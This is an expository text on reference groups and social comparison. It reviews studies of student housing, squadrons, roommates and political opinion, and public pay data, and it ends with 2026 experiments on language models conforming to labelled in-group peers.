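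## Student groups assigned by lot at Stanford and the Air Force Academy

In the 1950s, Stanford University used a lottery to decide where women lived after their first year. Most wanted to live on the Row, a line of former sorority houses. The psychologists Alberta and Sidney Siegel (1957), in *Reference Groups, Membership Groups, and Attitude Change*, followed 28 women who had asked to live there. Some drew good numbers and moved in, while the others went to less prestigious housing.

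The Siegels knew that women in the Row houses tended to be more authoritarian than women elsewhere on campus. Before the move and again a year later, they gave the 28 women a questionnaire about obedience to authority and hostility toward outsiders. By the end of that year, the women who had missed out could enter a new draw. If a woman tried again for the Row, the Siegels took this as a sign that it was still her reference group; otherwise, they assumed she now looked to the people she lived with.

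| Group | Home that year | Still wanted the Row? | Change in authoritarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a place | Row house | Yes | Smallest |
| Lost and tried again | Other housing | Yes | In between |
| Lost and did not try again | Other housing | No | Largest fall |

The groups averaged only about nine women each, so one or two unusual women could have greatly changed the results. Still, the pattern is what reference group theory would predict. Both groups of women who lost the draw lived in the same sort of housing, but those who had stopped wanting to live on the Row moved further from its outlook.

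However, only the first draw was random. It decided which women won a place, but the losers then split into two groups by choosing whether to try again. A woman who became less authoritarian for an unrelated reason, such as a course she took, might have started to find the Row snobbish and lost interest in it. In that case the selection problem returns, because her change of attitude would explain her change of reference group.

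This probably does not explain the whole result. Suppose housing has no effect, and half of the women become less authoritarian by 20 points wherever they live and also lose interest in the Row. Among the women who lost the lottery, those who try again will show no change and those who don't will show a fall of 20 points. The winners will include both kinds of women, because the lottery took no account of their attitudes, so their average will fall by 10 points, between the two groups of losers. In fact the winners changed less than either group, so where the women lived probably did affect their attitudes.

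It is harder to say whether their reference groups had a separate effect. Losing a lottery also gives people a reason to disparage the prize, and a woman who decided she had never much liked the Row might have rejected the views she associated with it. The Row would then have become a negative reference group, and her new housemates might have had little to do with the change.

### Squadrons designed to help weaker students

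Stanford's lottery put women in whichever houses had room, but at the US Air Force Academy three economists could decide who lived together. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) describes their experiment on about 2,700 students who entered the academy in 2007 and 2008. New students join squadrons, each with about 30 first-year members who live in adjacent rooms, eat and study together, and compete in the same sports teams. They have little chance to mix with anyone else in their first year, so a squadron is about as complete a membership group as a college can provide.

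For years the academy had assigned students to squadrons at random, except that it spread women, minorities, athletes and a few other groups evenly across them. Carrell and colleagues used the records of six earlier classes to estimate how the members of a squadron affected one another's grades. The academy suits such estimates unusually well because first-year students all take the same required courses and exams and can't choose their professors.

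In the Air Force Academy data, students whose school records predicted grades in the bottom third did better when more of their squadron had high scores on the verbal part of the SAT, the college admissions test. The estimated effect of going from no high scorers to a squadron made up entirely of them was 0.464 grade points, but no real squadron came near either extreme. For a more realistic increase of 10 percentage points, the estimate implies a rise of about 0.046 points in a weak student's average.

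About one in five students at the academy was then on academic probation. The academy's leaders wanted to reduce that number, and they let the economists design half of the squadrons. A computer program placed the weak students with as many high scorers as it could and moved most of the middling students into squadrons of their own. In the designed squadrons, high scorers made up 38 percent of a weak student's peers on average, compared with 28 percent in the earlier classes. The academy assigned the other half of the new students at random, as usual, and they served as the control group.

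The economists expected the weak students to gain and nobody else to lose. The table shows the difference in grade point average between students in the designed squadrons and those in the random ones. The overall average was about 2.8.

| Students by predicted grades | Predicted difference | Actual difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
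| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The weak students lost slightly more than the economists had expected them to gain. The difference in grades was small, but bad luck is unlikely to explain it. Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment 1,000 times, assuming their estimate was right, and the weak students got lower grades in only 39 of the simulations. The estimate also seems to have been sound, because in the same two years weak students in the randomly assigned squadrons still appeared to benefit from high scorers.

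### Whom the weaker students spent time with

Carrell and colleagues suspected that the students had formed smaller groups inside the squadrons. They asked the students to name up to five people they had studied with in their first year and up to five they had spent free time with. They then calculated how these lists would have differed between the designed and random squadrons if everyone had picked companions at random from their own squadron. Any further difference had to come from how students chose their companions.

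| Share of a weak student's companions | Difference if chosen at random | Actual difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Study partners who were also weak | +12.5 points | +17.1 points |
| Friends who were also weak | +13.5 points | +20.1 points |
| Study partners with high verbal scores | +10.3 points | +6.4 points |
| Friends with high verbal scores | +11.2 points | +0.4 points |

The last row shows that weak students in the designed squadrons made friends with hardly any more high scorers than similar students did in ordinary squadrons, even though the economists had placed them among many high scorers. In the second semester, when students had some choice of roommate, weak students in the designed squadrons were also 9.5 percentage points less likely than those in the control group to room with one of the strongest students. The mix of people available would explain only about half of that gap.

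A likely reason is that the designed squadrons made it easier for weak students to befriend only each other. Random assignment usually produces a mix of abilities, and a weak student who wants four or five friends will probably have to find some of them among stronger students. A designed squadron might contain 15 weak students and 15 strong ones, so a weak student could find all his friends among the other weak students.

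This fits the similarity principle, but the lists of friends don't show whose company the weak students wanted, because friendship also depends on the other person's choice. The strongest students in the designed squadrons avoided the weak ones, both as friends and as study partners. A weak student may have asked a strong one for help with calculus, gotten a cool reply, and gone back to other struggling students.

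The survey is also weak because only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, and they were recalling friendships from one or two years earlier. Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out another explanation, that weak students benefit from strong ones only when middling students are also around. Perhaps a middling student makes a better tutor because she has only just understood the problem herself. If this explanation is right, the weak students did worse because the program had moved the middling students elsewhere, and they would have done worse whomever they befriended.

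Nothing in the academy's records of earlier classes suggested that the contrast with brilliant people would discourage weak students. Weak students in those classes had done better with more high scorers around. By chance, a few squadrons had contained many weak students, many strong ones and few in between. Weak students in these squadrons did slightly better than other weak students under four of the five definitions of such a squadron that the economists tried, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

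### A week with strangers at Sciences Po

The academy experiment measured grades, which a student can raise by copying a friend's study habits without adopting the friend's values. *Friendship networks and political opinions* (Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, 2026) measured political opinions directly at Sciences Po, a French university that specializes in politics and social science. The study used the groups of about 16 that the university forms, in alphabetical order, for new students in the week before classes begin. The groups play games and tour Paris together. The university dissolves them at the end of the week and never uses them again.

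In March 2014, the researchers surveyed the students who had entered the previous August. The students placed themselves on a scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right) and named their friends. Across all possible pairs of students, the average gap was 1.93 points. According to an earlier version of the paper (Algan, Dalvit and colleagues, 2025), the gap was 0.16 points smaller for two students who had been in the same group. That is only 8 percent of the average gap, but the effect is surprisingly durable for one week of games, particularly as none of the activities were political.

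Being in the same group also made two students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends in March. On average, a student who met 15 people that week would therefore make two or three lasting friends she would not have made otherwise. The university chose the 15 people but not which of them she stayed friends with.

The researchers assumed that the week affected students' politics only through these lasting friendships. Under that assumption, dividing the effect on opinions by the effect on friendship gives an estimate of the effect of a friendship. With the earlier version's figures, 0.16 ÷ 0.17 gives a reduction in the gap of about 0.94 points, or roughly half the average gap. The estimate in the final version is 44 percent. The assumption is reasonable but probably not quite true, since two students from the same group who never became friends may still have had a mutual friend who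 influenced them both.

The effect was strongest among pairs who already had similar politics when they arrived. Once they were friends, these students tended to join the same political associations, and so spent more time discussing politics together. Among pairs who arrived with very different politics, friendship did not significantly change the gap. A socialist and a Gaullist who met on the tour of Paris could become good friends without discussing politics. This is the same pattern as Feldman's accentuation, but here the university had put the students together.

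The researchers used the same March survey to ask students to recall their earlier politics. A student who spent the winter arguing for the left alongside her new friends may recall being further left in August than she was. That would make some pairs look similar from the start when they had in fact converged. The error wouldn't affect the overall finding about groups, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it makes the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs less certain.

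### Roommates who disagree

The strongest evidence that people are influenced by companions they would not have chosen comes from roommates. Someone in a group of 16 or 30 can find congenial people and ignore the others, but nobody can form a subgroup within a pair. Universities that assign roommates at random also pair students who would seldom choose each other. *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (2024), a study of American students, reports that random assignment led to more roommates of different races, because students who could choose tended to room with people of their own race.

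The political scientist Logan Strother and his colleagues surveyed more than 1,600 first-year students at two large American universities twice, seven months apart, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views*. Over the year, students tended to move a little toward the politics of their assigned roommate, whether that roommate was more conservative or more liberal than they were, the researchers explain in TheScienceBreaker's *College roommates influence each others political ideology*. These students had not chosen the person they moved toward, and the Sciences Po researchers could not find the same movement toward someone who disagreed among friends.

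The two results may be compatible. Roommates are together every evening for most of a year, which makes it harder to avoid discussing an election. The Sciences Po students could drop anyone they disagreed with after a week. This would suggest that assigned groups have more effect when they are small and hard to leave. The Air Force squadrons were very hard to leave, but large enough for students to divide into smaller circles.

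Classmates are a useful comparison because students share a classroom with them but can mostly ignore them. The College Fix's *Peers, not professors, push students left politically* describes research at a large American state university. The research found that taking classes with mostly liberal classmates shifted students to the left by only about half a percent, and that liberal professors had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence than the roommate studies because students choose many of their classes. Conservative students, for example, were 53 percent less likely than others to take courses on subjects such as feminism and race.

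Assigned classmates can still matter. Brazil's largest university assigns first-year students to classrooms at random, and according to *Peers' influence on political choices*, students with more politically involved classmates participated more in politics, knew more about it and moved toward the political center. They may have moved because they learned more about politics and found their old positions harder to defend, rather than because they adopted their classmates' values.

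The same doubt applies to roommates. In *Reference Groups*, Hyman acknowledged that a membership group can change people's attitudes through "prolonged doses of socialization" even if it never becomes their reference group. A student may become slightly more conservative because her roommate told her things she didn't know about taxes, yet still care only about what her friends at home think of her. An outsider can control whom she lives with, and apparently some of what she believes, but whether her roommate's opinion matters to her depends on the two of them.

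An outsider might also try to influence that by reminding people of a group they already belong to. In experiments published in 1952, W. W. Charters and Newcomb found that people reminded of such a group could become more likely to use its norms as a standard, but that some reacted against the group instead. Later research cast doubt on even these findings, and Hyman knew of no evidence that the reminders had lasting effects.

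The Siegels at least knew whether each woman had tried again for the Row, which was a sign of whom she looked to that was separate from her attitudes. Roommate researchers could get a similar sign by asking students early in the year how close they felt to their roommate and whether they cared what the roommate thought. If students moved just as far toward roommates they disliked, the influence would have little to do with reference groups.

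## Whose pay people compare with their own

Few adults choose their coworkers, but they can also compare their pay with that of relatives, old classmates or people on television. The sociologist W. G. Runciman surveyed about 1,400 adults in England and Wales in 1962 to find out how widely people compared their pay. He hoped to explain why people with a small share of the country's income didn't resent it more. He published the results in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* in 1966.

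Runciman's interviewers asked whether any other sorts of people were "doing noticeably better at the moment" than the respondent and their family. If so, they asked what sort of people, and whether the respondent approved. Scase (1974) reports in *Social democracy in Sweden* that 27 percent of manual workers could think of nobody. Of those who could, only 19 percent named non-manual workers, which is about one manual worker in seven overall. The others who named somebody tended to mention other manual workers, or people whose circumstances differed from their own, such as those who had no children, were in good health or worked nights.

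Runciman concluded that people mostly compare themselves with others in similar situations, and so don't see how unequal the country is. For example, a docker who envies the night shift can complain about shifts without having any opinion about stockbrokers.

The words "at the moment" in the question may have encouraged such answers by making a docker think of people who had recently become better off, rather than surgeons, who had always earned more than he did. In 1970 Richard Scase left those words out when he asked 128 workers at an English engineering factory whether they could think of people who were better off than "workers like yourself". Twenty-two percent could think of nobody, and 21 percent of those who could think of someone named non-manual people, including "the rich". These figures are so close to Runciman's that "at the moment" probably made little difference, although "workers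 like yourself" may have brought other workers to mind.

### What it takes to feel deprived

Runciman also gave relative deprivation the definition it had lacked in *The American Soldier*. As Rose (2006), in *Social Comparisons and Social Order*, summarizes it, a person is relatively deprived of something when four conditions hold:

1. The person does not have it.
2. The person sees others as having it, or remembers having it, or expects to have it one day.
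3. The person wants it.
4. The person thinks it feasible that they should have it.

Runciman's questionnaire asked about foreign holidays, among other luxuries. Suppose a machinist has never had a foreign holiday, knows that the family next door went to Spain, and would like to go too. He is relatively deprived of such a holiday if he thinks his family could reasonably expect one, but not if he thinks Spain isn't for people like him, even though he goes without the holiday in both cases.

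The fourth condition keeps mere daydreams from counting as deprivation, but it also excludes people who have given up hope, even if others deliberately kept them down. None of the four conditions includes anger or injustice, which Pettigrew later made part of the definition.

Runciman's distinction between personal and group deprivation applies here too, since the machinist may resent a workmate's promotion or the advantages of clerks in general. The survey question was about "you and your family", which seems more likely to prompt the personal kind, so it isn't surprising that people mentioned couples without children.

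### Do narrow comparisons keep people content?

Runciman's explanation of English calm depends on narrow comparisons making people more satisfied. Martin Harrop tested this in a study completed in 1979. He expected that people who compared themselves with fewer groups would be more satisfied with their position, and that satisfied people would be less interested in egalitarian policies. Rose reports that Harrop found no relationship between the range of people's comparisons and their satisfaction. Harrop suspected that people compared themselves mostly with their own past. If so, a family that had just bought its first refrigerator might have been content no matter whom else it compared itself with.

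Scase tried a different approach and compared the English factory with a similar one in Sweden, where he interviewed 122 workers.

| | English workers | Swedish workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could think of nobody better off | 22% | 8% |
| Named non-manual people, among those who could think of somebody | 21% | 53% |
| Thought they earned less than white-collar staff at their factory | 23% | 63% |
| Thought they had worse promotion prospects than white-collar staff | 33% | 80% |

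The Swedish workers noticed more inequality than the English workers did, although inequality was slightly lower in Sweden. In both factories, white-collar employees aged about 40 could earn roughly a third more than the best-paid manual workers. Senior managers could earn nearly three times as much as the best-paid manual workers in England, and two and a quarter times as much in Sweden. Yet 44 percent of the English workers thought they earned more than the office staff. Some may have been right, if they were thinking of junior clerks.

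Scase argued that Swedish workers compared themselves with white-collar staff because their unions and their party kept drawing attention to the differences between them. Sweden's largest union confederation represented mainly manual workers and campaigned openly against the advantages of white-collar staff. The Social Democrats had also made equality the theme of their 1970 election campaign. Britain's Trades Union Congress included both manual and white-collar unions, so it was in a worse position to complain about some of its members on behalf of others.

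Scase conceded that the influence could run the other way, since radical workers may create radical unions. A similar objection applies to Runciman. A man who is already angry about his pay may look for somebody whose pay justifies his anger, in which case his resentment determines the comparison. Hyman had found something like this in 1942, when people's politics seemed to guide which groups they compared themselves with.

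One of Scase's results supports the objection rather well. Of the 37 Swedish workers who believed they earned about the same as white-collar staff, 35 disapproved, compared with only eight of the 32 English workers who believed the same. The Swedes did not think office staff earned more, so they seem to have disapproved because they already believed that manual workers *deserved* more. Scase studied one factory in each country and interviewed each worker once, so it is impossible to say how common this is.

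Later British research suggests that comparisons have stayed fairly narrow. *Inequality and Quiescence* (Pahl, Rose and Spencer, 2007) reports on six interviews and four focus groups held in 2005 and 2006 with working parents aged 35 to 50. The participants compared lifestyles and purchases more than class positions, and they resented neither the very rich nor acquaintances who had done better. However, this was a small pilot study, and participants may have been reluctant to admit envy in a focus group.

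The British Social Attitudes survey gives firmer evidence about what people know. In 1999, respondents estimated what various jobs paid and said what those jobs ought to pay. Rose reports the following averages.

| Job | People's estimate | What it should pay | Actual pay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shop assistant | £9,000 | £12,000 | £10,300 |
| Skilled factory worker | £15,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
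| Family doctor | £35,000 | £40,000 | £50,800 |
| Chairman of a large corporation | £125,000 | £75,000 | £555,000 |

On average, people's estimates were reasonable for ordinary jobs but far too low for the chairman, as Runciman would have predicted. Individual estimates varied widely, from £1,900 to £35,000 for the skilled worker. But even on their own low estimate, people thought the chairman earned £50,000 too much. They knew about the inequality and disliked it, so ignorance can't be the whole reason they put up with it.

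### Gaps that people can explain

Patchen's industrial workers, who could accept earning less than someone older or better educated, suggest another reason. In his 1961 study, set in an oil refinery, he argued that people who compare wages also compare whatever they think wages should depend on, and that they ask themselves whether two ratios match:

my pay ÷ their pay

my standing on what justifies pay ÷ their standing on what justifies pay

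Suppose a refinery operator earns $90 a week and an inspector earns $120, so the ratio of their pay is 0.75. If the operator thinks his schooling and experience are worth about three quarters of the inspector's, the ratio of their qualifications matches the ratio of their pay, and he has no grievance. If he thinks they are equally qualified, the ratio of their qualifications is 1, and he sees the $30 difference as unfair. People don't do this calculation in their heads, but the idea explains how a worker can compare his pay with a better-paid worker's without resentment.

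Patchen's result complicates the similarity principle. Festinger's runner looks for somebody similar because she learns more from the comparison. For Patchen's operator, similarity makes the comparison hurt, and he can avoid the hurt by choosing someone who differs from him in a way that excuses the gap in pay. The result may also help explain why participants in laboratory experiments so often chose to look at people who were doing better, though those participants had fewer such excuses.

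But Patchen also found men who chose comparisons that made them feel worse. According to *Reference Groups*, he thought they were laying claim to a higher position in the future. When a young operator with a technical diploma says he should earn as much as the foreman, he is talking partly about his pay but also about his plans to move up. Workmates also influenced the choice, because their talk made certain groups hard to ignore.

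The justification may also come after the comparison. An operator who discovers that a colleague earns more may only then remember that the colleague went to night school. The justification would still reduce his resentment, but it wouldn't have guided his choice of whom to compare himself with.

The Amba workers who accepted lower wages from Europeans than they would have from another African tribe are an extreme case of people who had stopped comparing themselves with a richer group. They reasoned that making Europeans wealthier would not change where the Amba stood, while cheap labor for another tribe might help a rival get ahead. The Amba worked for Europeans and could see how they lived, so contact alone did not lead them to compare.

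Luck may work like schooling. The economist Peter Kuhn and others found that people did not become less happy when their neighbors won the lottery. A new car next door is easy to see, but everybody knows the winnings paid for it, and it doesn't reflect on anyone else's work.

### Whom Europeans say they look at

Runciman and Scase had to infer reference groups from the people their respondents mentioned. In 2006 and 2007 the European Social Survey asked workers whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own. *Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2010) analyzes the answers from 18 countries. The first column of figures below comes from an earlier version of the paper (Clark and Senik, 2009) and covers about 19,000 people. The second column leaves out those who said they didn't compare.

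| Answer | All workers | Workers who named a group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work colleagues | 36% | 57% |
| Friends | 15% | 23% |
| Other people | 7% | 11% |
| Family members | 6% | 9% |
| Don't compare | 36% | |

Some people who deny comparing incomes probably do it anyway. A quarter of the workers said that comparing incomes was "not at all important" to them, yet 27 percent of these named a group when asked for one, most often their colleagues. People don't like to admit to comparing incomes, but a survey that offers a list of groups may also push them to name one they seldom think about.

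Clark and Senik found that people tended to compare themselves with those they met most, which suggests that daily contact influences the choice. Self-employed workers were less likely to choose colleagues and more likely to choose friends or family. People who socialized often were more likely to choose friends, and those with longer contracted hours compared themselves more with colleagues. People who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays compared themselves more in general, and especially with "other people".

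Values also had some influence. People who thought it important to be rich compared more, particularly with their colleagues. The attitude may come first and direct attention, which is Scase's problem again, or people who often compare salaries may come to think that money matters.

Contact can't explain every comparison, because people also compare themselves with others they may not have seen for years. Claudia Senik also studied a survey of 25 formerly communist countries, which asked people how their standard of living compared with that of others they had known before 1989. Doing worse than former schoolmates or colleagues damaged well-being more than a low position on the social ladder did. Perhaps this is because old classmates started from the same place, so people have few of the excuses in Patchen's second ratio for doing worse.

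Workers who attached more importance to comparison were less happy. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who called it "very important" were about half a point less happy than those who called it "not at all important", after Clark and Senik had allowed for income, age, country and other differences. Comparing may make people unhappy, but Clark and Senik point out that unhappy people may instead compare more to explain their unhappiness. The survey asked everyone only once, so researchers can't use it to distinguish between these explanations. To do that, they need a way to make people compare who otherwise would not have.

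### A newspaper publishes the salaries

In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee*, a California newspaper, put the pay of every state employee on a searchable website. The site covered staff at the University of California, from cleaners to professors. The salaries had always been public, but until then people had to request them in writing.

Four economists saw that they could create an experiment by telling only some people about the site. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of employees at three campuses, told them where to find the website, and asked whether they had known about it. A few days later they surveyed everyone on those campuses about their pay, their jobs and whether they intended to look for another one. An earlier version, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), sets out the reasoning. They supposed that a worker's satisfaction has two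 parts:

satisfaction = *u*(*w*) + *v*(*w* − *m*)

Here *w* is the worker's own pay and *m* is what she believes her reference group earns. The first part is what her pay is worth to her in itself, and the second is how she feels about the difference between *w* and *m*. They assumed that people who haven't seen the website think their colleagues earn about as much as they do, so the second part is zero until they look.

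In a department where the typical salary is $60,000, one employee might earn $50,000 and another $70,000. When they look at the website, the first learns that she earns $10,000 less than is typical, and the second that she earns $10,000 more. If people care directly about relative pay, the first should become less satisfied and the second more satisfied. If people also dislike being behind more than they like being ahead, the first employee's satisfaction will fall by more than the second's rises.

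A rival theory predicts the opposite. It holds that workers care about colleagues' pay only as a forecast of their own. If so, the employee on $50,000 should be pleased, because her department evidently pays more than she thought, while the one on $70,000 has learned that there is little room for a raise.

The results went against the forecast theory. Employees paid below the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied with their pay and their work, and more of them said they would look for another job. Employees above the median were no more satisfied than before. The negative effects were largest in the lowest-paid quarter of each unit, and a person's rank mattered more than the dollar gap with their colleagues. David Card told the American radio program Marketplace in 2010 that the team had found "absolutely no evidence" that low earners were encouraged by having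 room to rise.

The email raised the share of people who used the website from about 20 percent to nearly 50 percent, so only about 30 in every 100 recipients looked because of it. The difference in satisfaction between the two groups therefore understates the effect of looking. If the email affected people only by sending them to the website, the effect of looking was a little over three times the measured difference (about 1 ÷ 0.3).

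The main weakness is that only about a fifth of employees answered the survey. People who had just learned they were the worst paid in their office may have been especially keen to answer, or especially unwilling. The economists also worried that an email about pay inequality might upset people by itself, so they sent some employees in Los Angeles a similar email about a different website, which listed only the salaries of top administrators.

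The better-paid employees gained nothing, which is odd because upward and downward comparisons had effects of similar size in the laboratory. Patchen's ratios suggest that these employees may have expected higher pay because they already thought they were better at the job than their colleagues. The employee on $50,000 probably didn't think she was worse at her job, so she had no similar reason to expect lower pay.

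### The boss's pay and the pay of equals

The forecast theory did better at a large bank in Asia. For *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022), the economists Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia asked 2,060 of the bank's employees to guess the average pay of people in the same position and of managers above them, and rewarded accurate guesses. They then gave a random selection of the employees the correct figures, and used the bank's records to track everyone's work.

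Many of the guesses were wrong, and on average employees underestimated what managers earned. This let Cullen and Perez-Truglia measure how employees responded to learning that a group earned more than they had thought. Employees worked about 1.5 percent more hours when they raised their estimate of managers' pay by 10 percent, but about 9 percent fewer when they raised their estimate of their peers' pay by the same amount. The number of emails they sent and the sales they made also rose in the first case and fell in the second.

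Aspiration could explain the difference. A manager's salary shows an employee what she may earn if she does well, while a peer's higher salary shows only that she could already be earning more. The economist Albert Hirschman had compared this to a traffic jam in a two-lane tunnel. When the other lane begins to move, the drivers who are still stuck are pleased at first because they expect their turn to come soon, but they become furious if it doesn't.

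Some details of the bank experiment fit this explanation. Employees who learned that managers earned more than they had thought also became more optimistic about their own pay in five years. They worked harder mainly when they learned about managers only a few promotions above them. A cashier can imagine becoming a branch manager more easily than running the bank. This is similar to Merton's view that people adopt a higher group as their own standard only where they have some chance of entering it.

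Patchen's idea would explain why the news about managers' pay did no harm, but not why people worked harder. Employees can accept that managers earn more because managers have more responsibility and usually more experience, but those reasons don't justify a peer's higher pay.

A more skeptical explanation is financial and involves no reference group. An employee who learns that managers earn more than she thought has a better financial reason to work for promotion, whether or not she admires them or measures herself against them. One way to test this is to check whether employees close to retirement, or in jobs with no path to promotion, also worked harder when they learned what managers earned. If they did, the prospect of more money couldn't be the reason.

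The California result is hard to reconcile with aspiration. A university department contains junior and senior people, so some of the employees who felt worse must have been looking at salaries they could hope to earn one day. The California result may differ from the bank's partly because the two studies measured different things. The Californians reported how they felt, while the bank recorded how people worked, and someone can resent the boss's salary and still work harder in the hope of earning it. The Californians also saw the pay of named individuals, who might include a better-paid colleague in the same job.

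Clark and Senik cite evidence from Denmark that workers were more satisfied when others in the same firm earned more. This looks like Hirschman's tunnel again, but a firm that pays its other workers well may also have good managers and pleasant offices, which could explain the satisfaction. The California experiment deserves more weight because the email went to people at random, which avoids this problem.

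### Looking for a salary and happening to see it

Both experiments determined when people compared their pay, but only the one at the bank also determined whose pay they saw. The Californian website listed every state employee, so a lecturer could have looked up the governor. Four fifths of the people who used the site because of the email said they had looked up colleagues in their own department. This is better evidence about choice than a survey question, because it concerns what people did when they could easily have looked up almost anyone on the state payroll.

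To search for a salary, though, people first have to think of somebody, and at work the names that come to mind are those of people who work nearby. An email had also prompted these employees to look. The site had been open for at least seven months when the first emails went out, and only a fifth of the employees who received no email reported having used it. It seems that many people will compare their pay with others' when prompted, but won't seek out the comparison themselves.

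Norway's tax records have long been public, and in 2001 newspapers put them online, where anybody could look up a neighbor's income. In *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), Perez-Truglia found that the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 percent. People already knew roughly where they stood, but now they could check, and so could everyone they knew. Some of the change may therefore have come from knowing that others could see their income, rather than from comparing it with other people's.

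In 2014 the Norwegian government began to let people see who had looked up their income, and the number of searches fell by more than four fifths. Incomes were as available as before, but people could now be embarrassed by getting caught, and apparently most searches weren't worth that risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people compare themselves with whatever is visible. They seem to have been choosing whether to look even when searches were anonymous.

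People's surroundings probably limit whose pay they can compare with their own, and people partly choose within those limits. They encounter colleagues through work, clerks through unions, and celebrities through television, though few people seem to take celebrities seriously as a standard for their own pay. They can avoid learning a salary they would rather not know, or find a reason why it doesn't count. They have the least choice when someone shows them the pay of an equal, because they can't avoid knowing it or explain the difference.

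Governments are making such comparisons more common. The European Union gave its members until June 2026 to put a directive on pay transparency into national law. Under it, workers can ask their employer for the average pay, separately for women and men, of people who do the same work or work of equal value. The directive is meant to expose unfair pay differences between the sexes, but it also affects which comparisons workers can make. A warehouse worker can find out what her equals earn on average, but has no similar right to learn what the managers earn. It is too early to know how many people will ask. If they react as the employees of the Asian bank did, those who discover that they earn less than their equals will work less, and they won't have learned the managers' pay, which might have encouraged them.

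## Language-model agents that follow their own group

An experimenter can write a group membership into a language model's prompt and keep everything else the same, though the model may not identify with that group. With people, a university can decide whom a student lives with, and an employer can decide whose pay a worker sees, but neither can decide which group that person identifies with. Several researchers ran experiments of this kind on language models in 2026, mostly because companies now run AI agents in teams, and a team is less reliable when its agents copy one another's mistakes. The researchers borrowed their designs from social psychology and some of their reasoning from self-categorization theory.

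This theory, which the psychologist John Turner and others developed in the 1980s, holds that people consider the views of others in their own category valid. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, explains that people can categorize themselves at many levels, from a few like-minded friends to the whole human species. When they are unsure what to believe, they assume that others in the same category see the world much as they do, and treat their opinions as evidence. Turner called this "referent informational influence", partly to honour early work on reference groups by Kelley and others.

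Turner was answering Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, who in 1955 had divided social influence into two kinds. Under informational influence, people use others' judgments as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, they go along with others to win approval or avoid disapproval. Kelley used "normative" differently, since his normative reference group supplies a person's values, while Deutsch and Gerard's normative influence may leave those values unchanged. Turner objected that their division did not account for people sincerely believing something because their own group believes it.

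The theory also suggests how people come to use one reference group rather than another. Spears describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues in which each discussion group had a British man and woman and a Dutch man and woman. Their opinions diverged by nationality when they discussed whether British food was bad, and by gender when they discussed whether television should show more sport. On this account, the topic makes one of people's memberships relevant, so they don't have to choose a reference group.

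### What a label does to people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several confederates had all chosen an obviously wrong line. His participants gave the same wrong answer about a third of the time. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, repeated the experiment with psychology students and varied who they believed the confederates were. Participants followed the wrong majority on 58 percent of trials when they thought the confederates were fellow psychology students, and on 8 percent when they thought the confederates studied ancient history.

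Abrams and colleagues seem to have had no condition without a group label. The 32 percent that later writers sometimes give as the rate for one, between these two figures, appears to be the average for the whole experiment. *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović, 2019) provides a better comparison. Its participants conformed on 52 percent of trials when the experimenter presented the confederates as fellow Bosniaks, 35 percent when he mentioned no ethnicity, and 16 percent when he presented them as Serbs.

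Ethnicity has nothing to do with judging lines, whereas Abrams's participants might have expected psychology students to be better at a psychology experiment. But the ethnicity study had only 76 usable participants, and the researchers did not assign people to the unlabeled condition at random. The war of the 1990s may also have given a Bosniak student reasons to disagree with five Serbs that would not apply to most out-groups. Milder group labels can matter much less. In Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey's *Peer influence* (2013), 24 participants matched an in-group member's estimate on 67.8 percent of trials and an out-group member's on 65.4 percent.

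Abrams and colleagues also had some participants answer privately. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) reports that conformity then fell from 58 to 33 percent. Being watched pressured participants to conform only when the watchers belonged to their own group. So a good part of the in-group effect seems to have come from wanting the group's approval, and only the rest can have come from sincerely believing that the group was right.

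### Seven wrong peers

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave a similar test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, science questions and logic puzzles. Each model first answered a question alone. If it answered correctly, the researchers repeated the question in a new conversation, this time after text giving the answers of seven invented participants, who all chose the same wrong option.

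One sentence in the prompt assigned the model to a group, and a label beside each participant's answer showed that participant's group. There were three pairs of labels: Blue or Green, which were arbitrary; AI assistant or human; and the model's own family (such as Llama) or GPT. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer on 13.3 percent of trials.

| Kind of label | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
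|---|---:|---:|
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

These changes are small in percentage points compared with those in Sarajevo, but the models also conformed less to begin with. Proportionally, an out-group label cut conformity by 43 percent in the models and 55 percent in the Bosniak students, which is not a big difference. An in-group label raised it by about a quarter in the models and almost half in the students. The models' response to the out-group label was therefore closer to the students' than their response to the in-group label was.

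The meaningless colors had the largest effect on how models treated outsiders. This resembles the human "minimal group" experiments of the 1970s, in which people favored strangers who shared only an arbitrary category with them. But a model may have some reason to think GPT models are good at science questions, while it knows nothing about Group Green. The model may also take the label as a hint that groups matter, since the label has no other purpose in the prompt. Soffer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the sentence produces anything like self-categorization or only a shallow association between a label and an expected answer.

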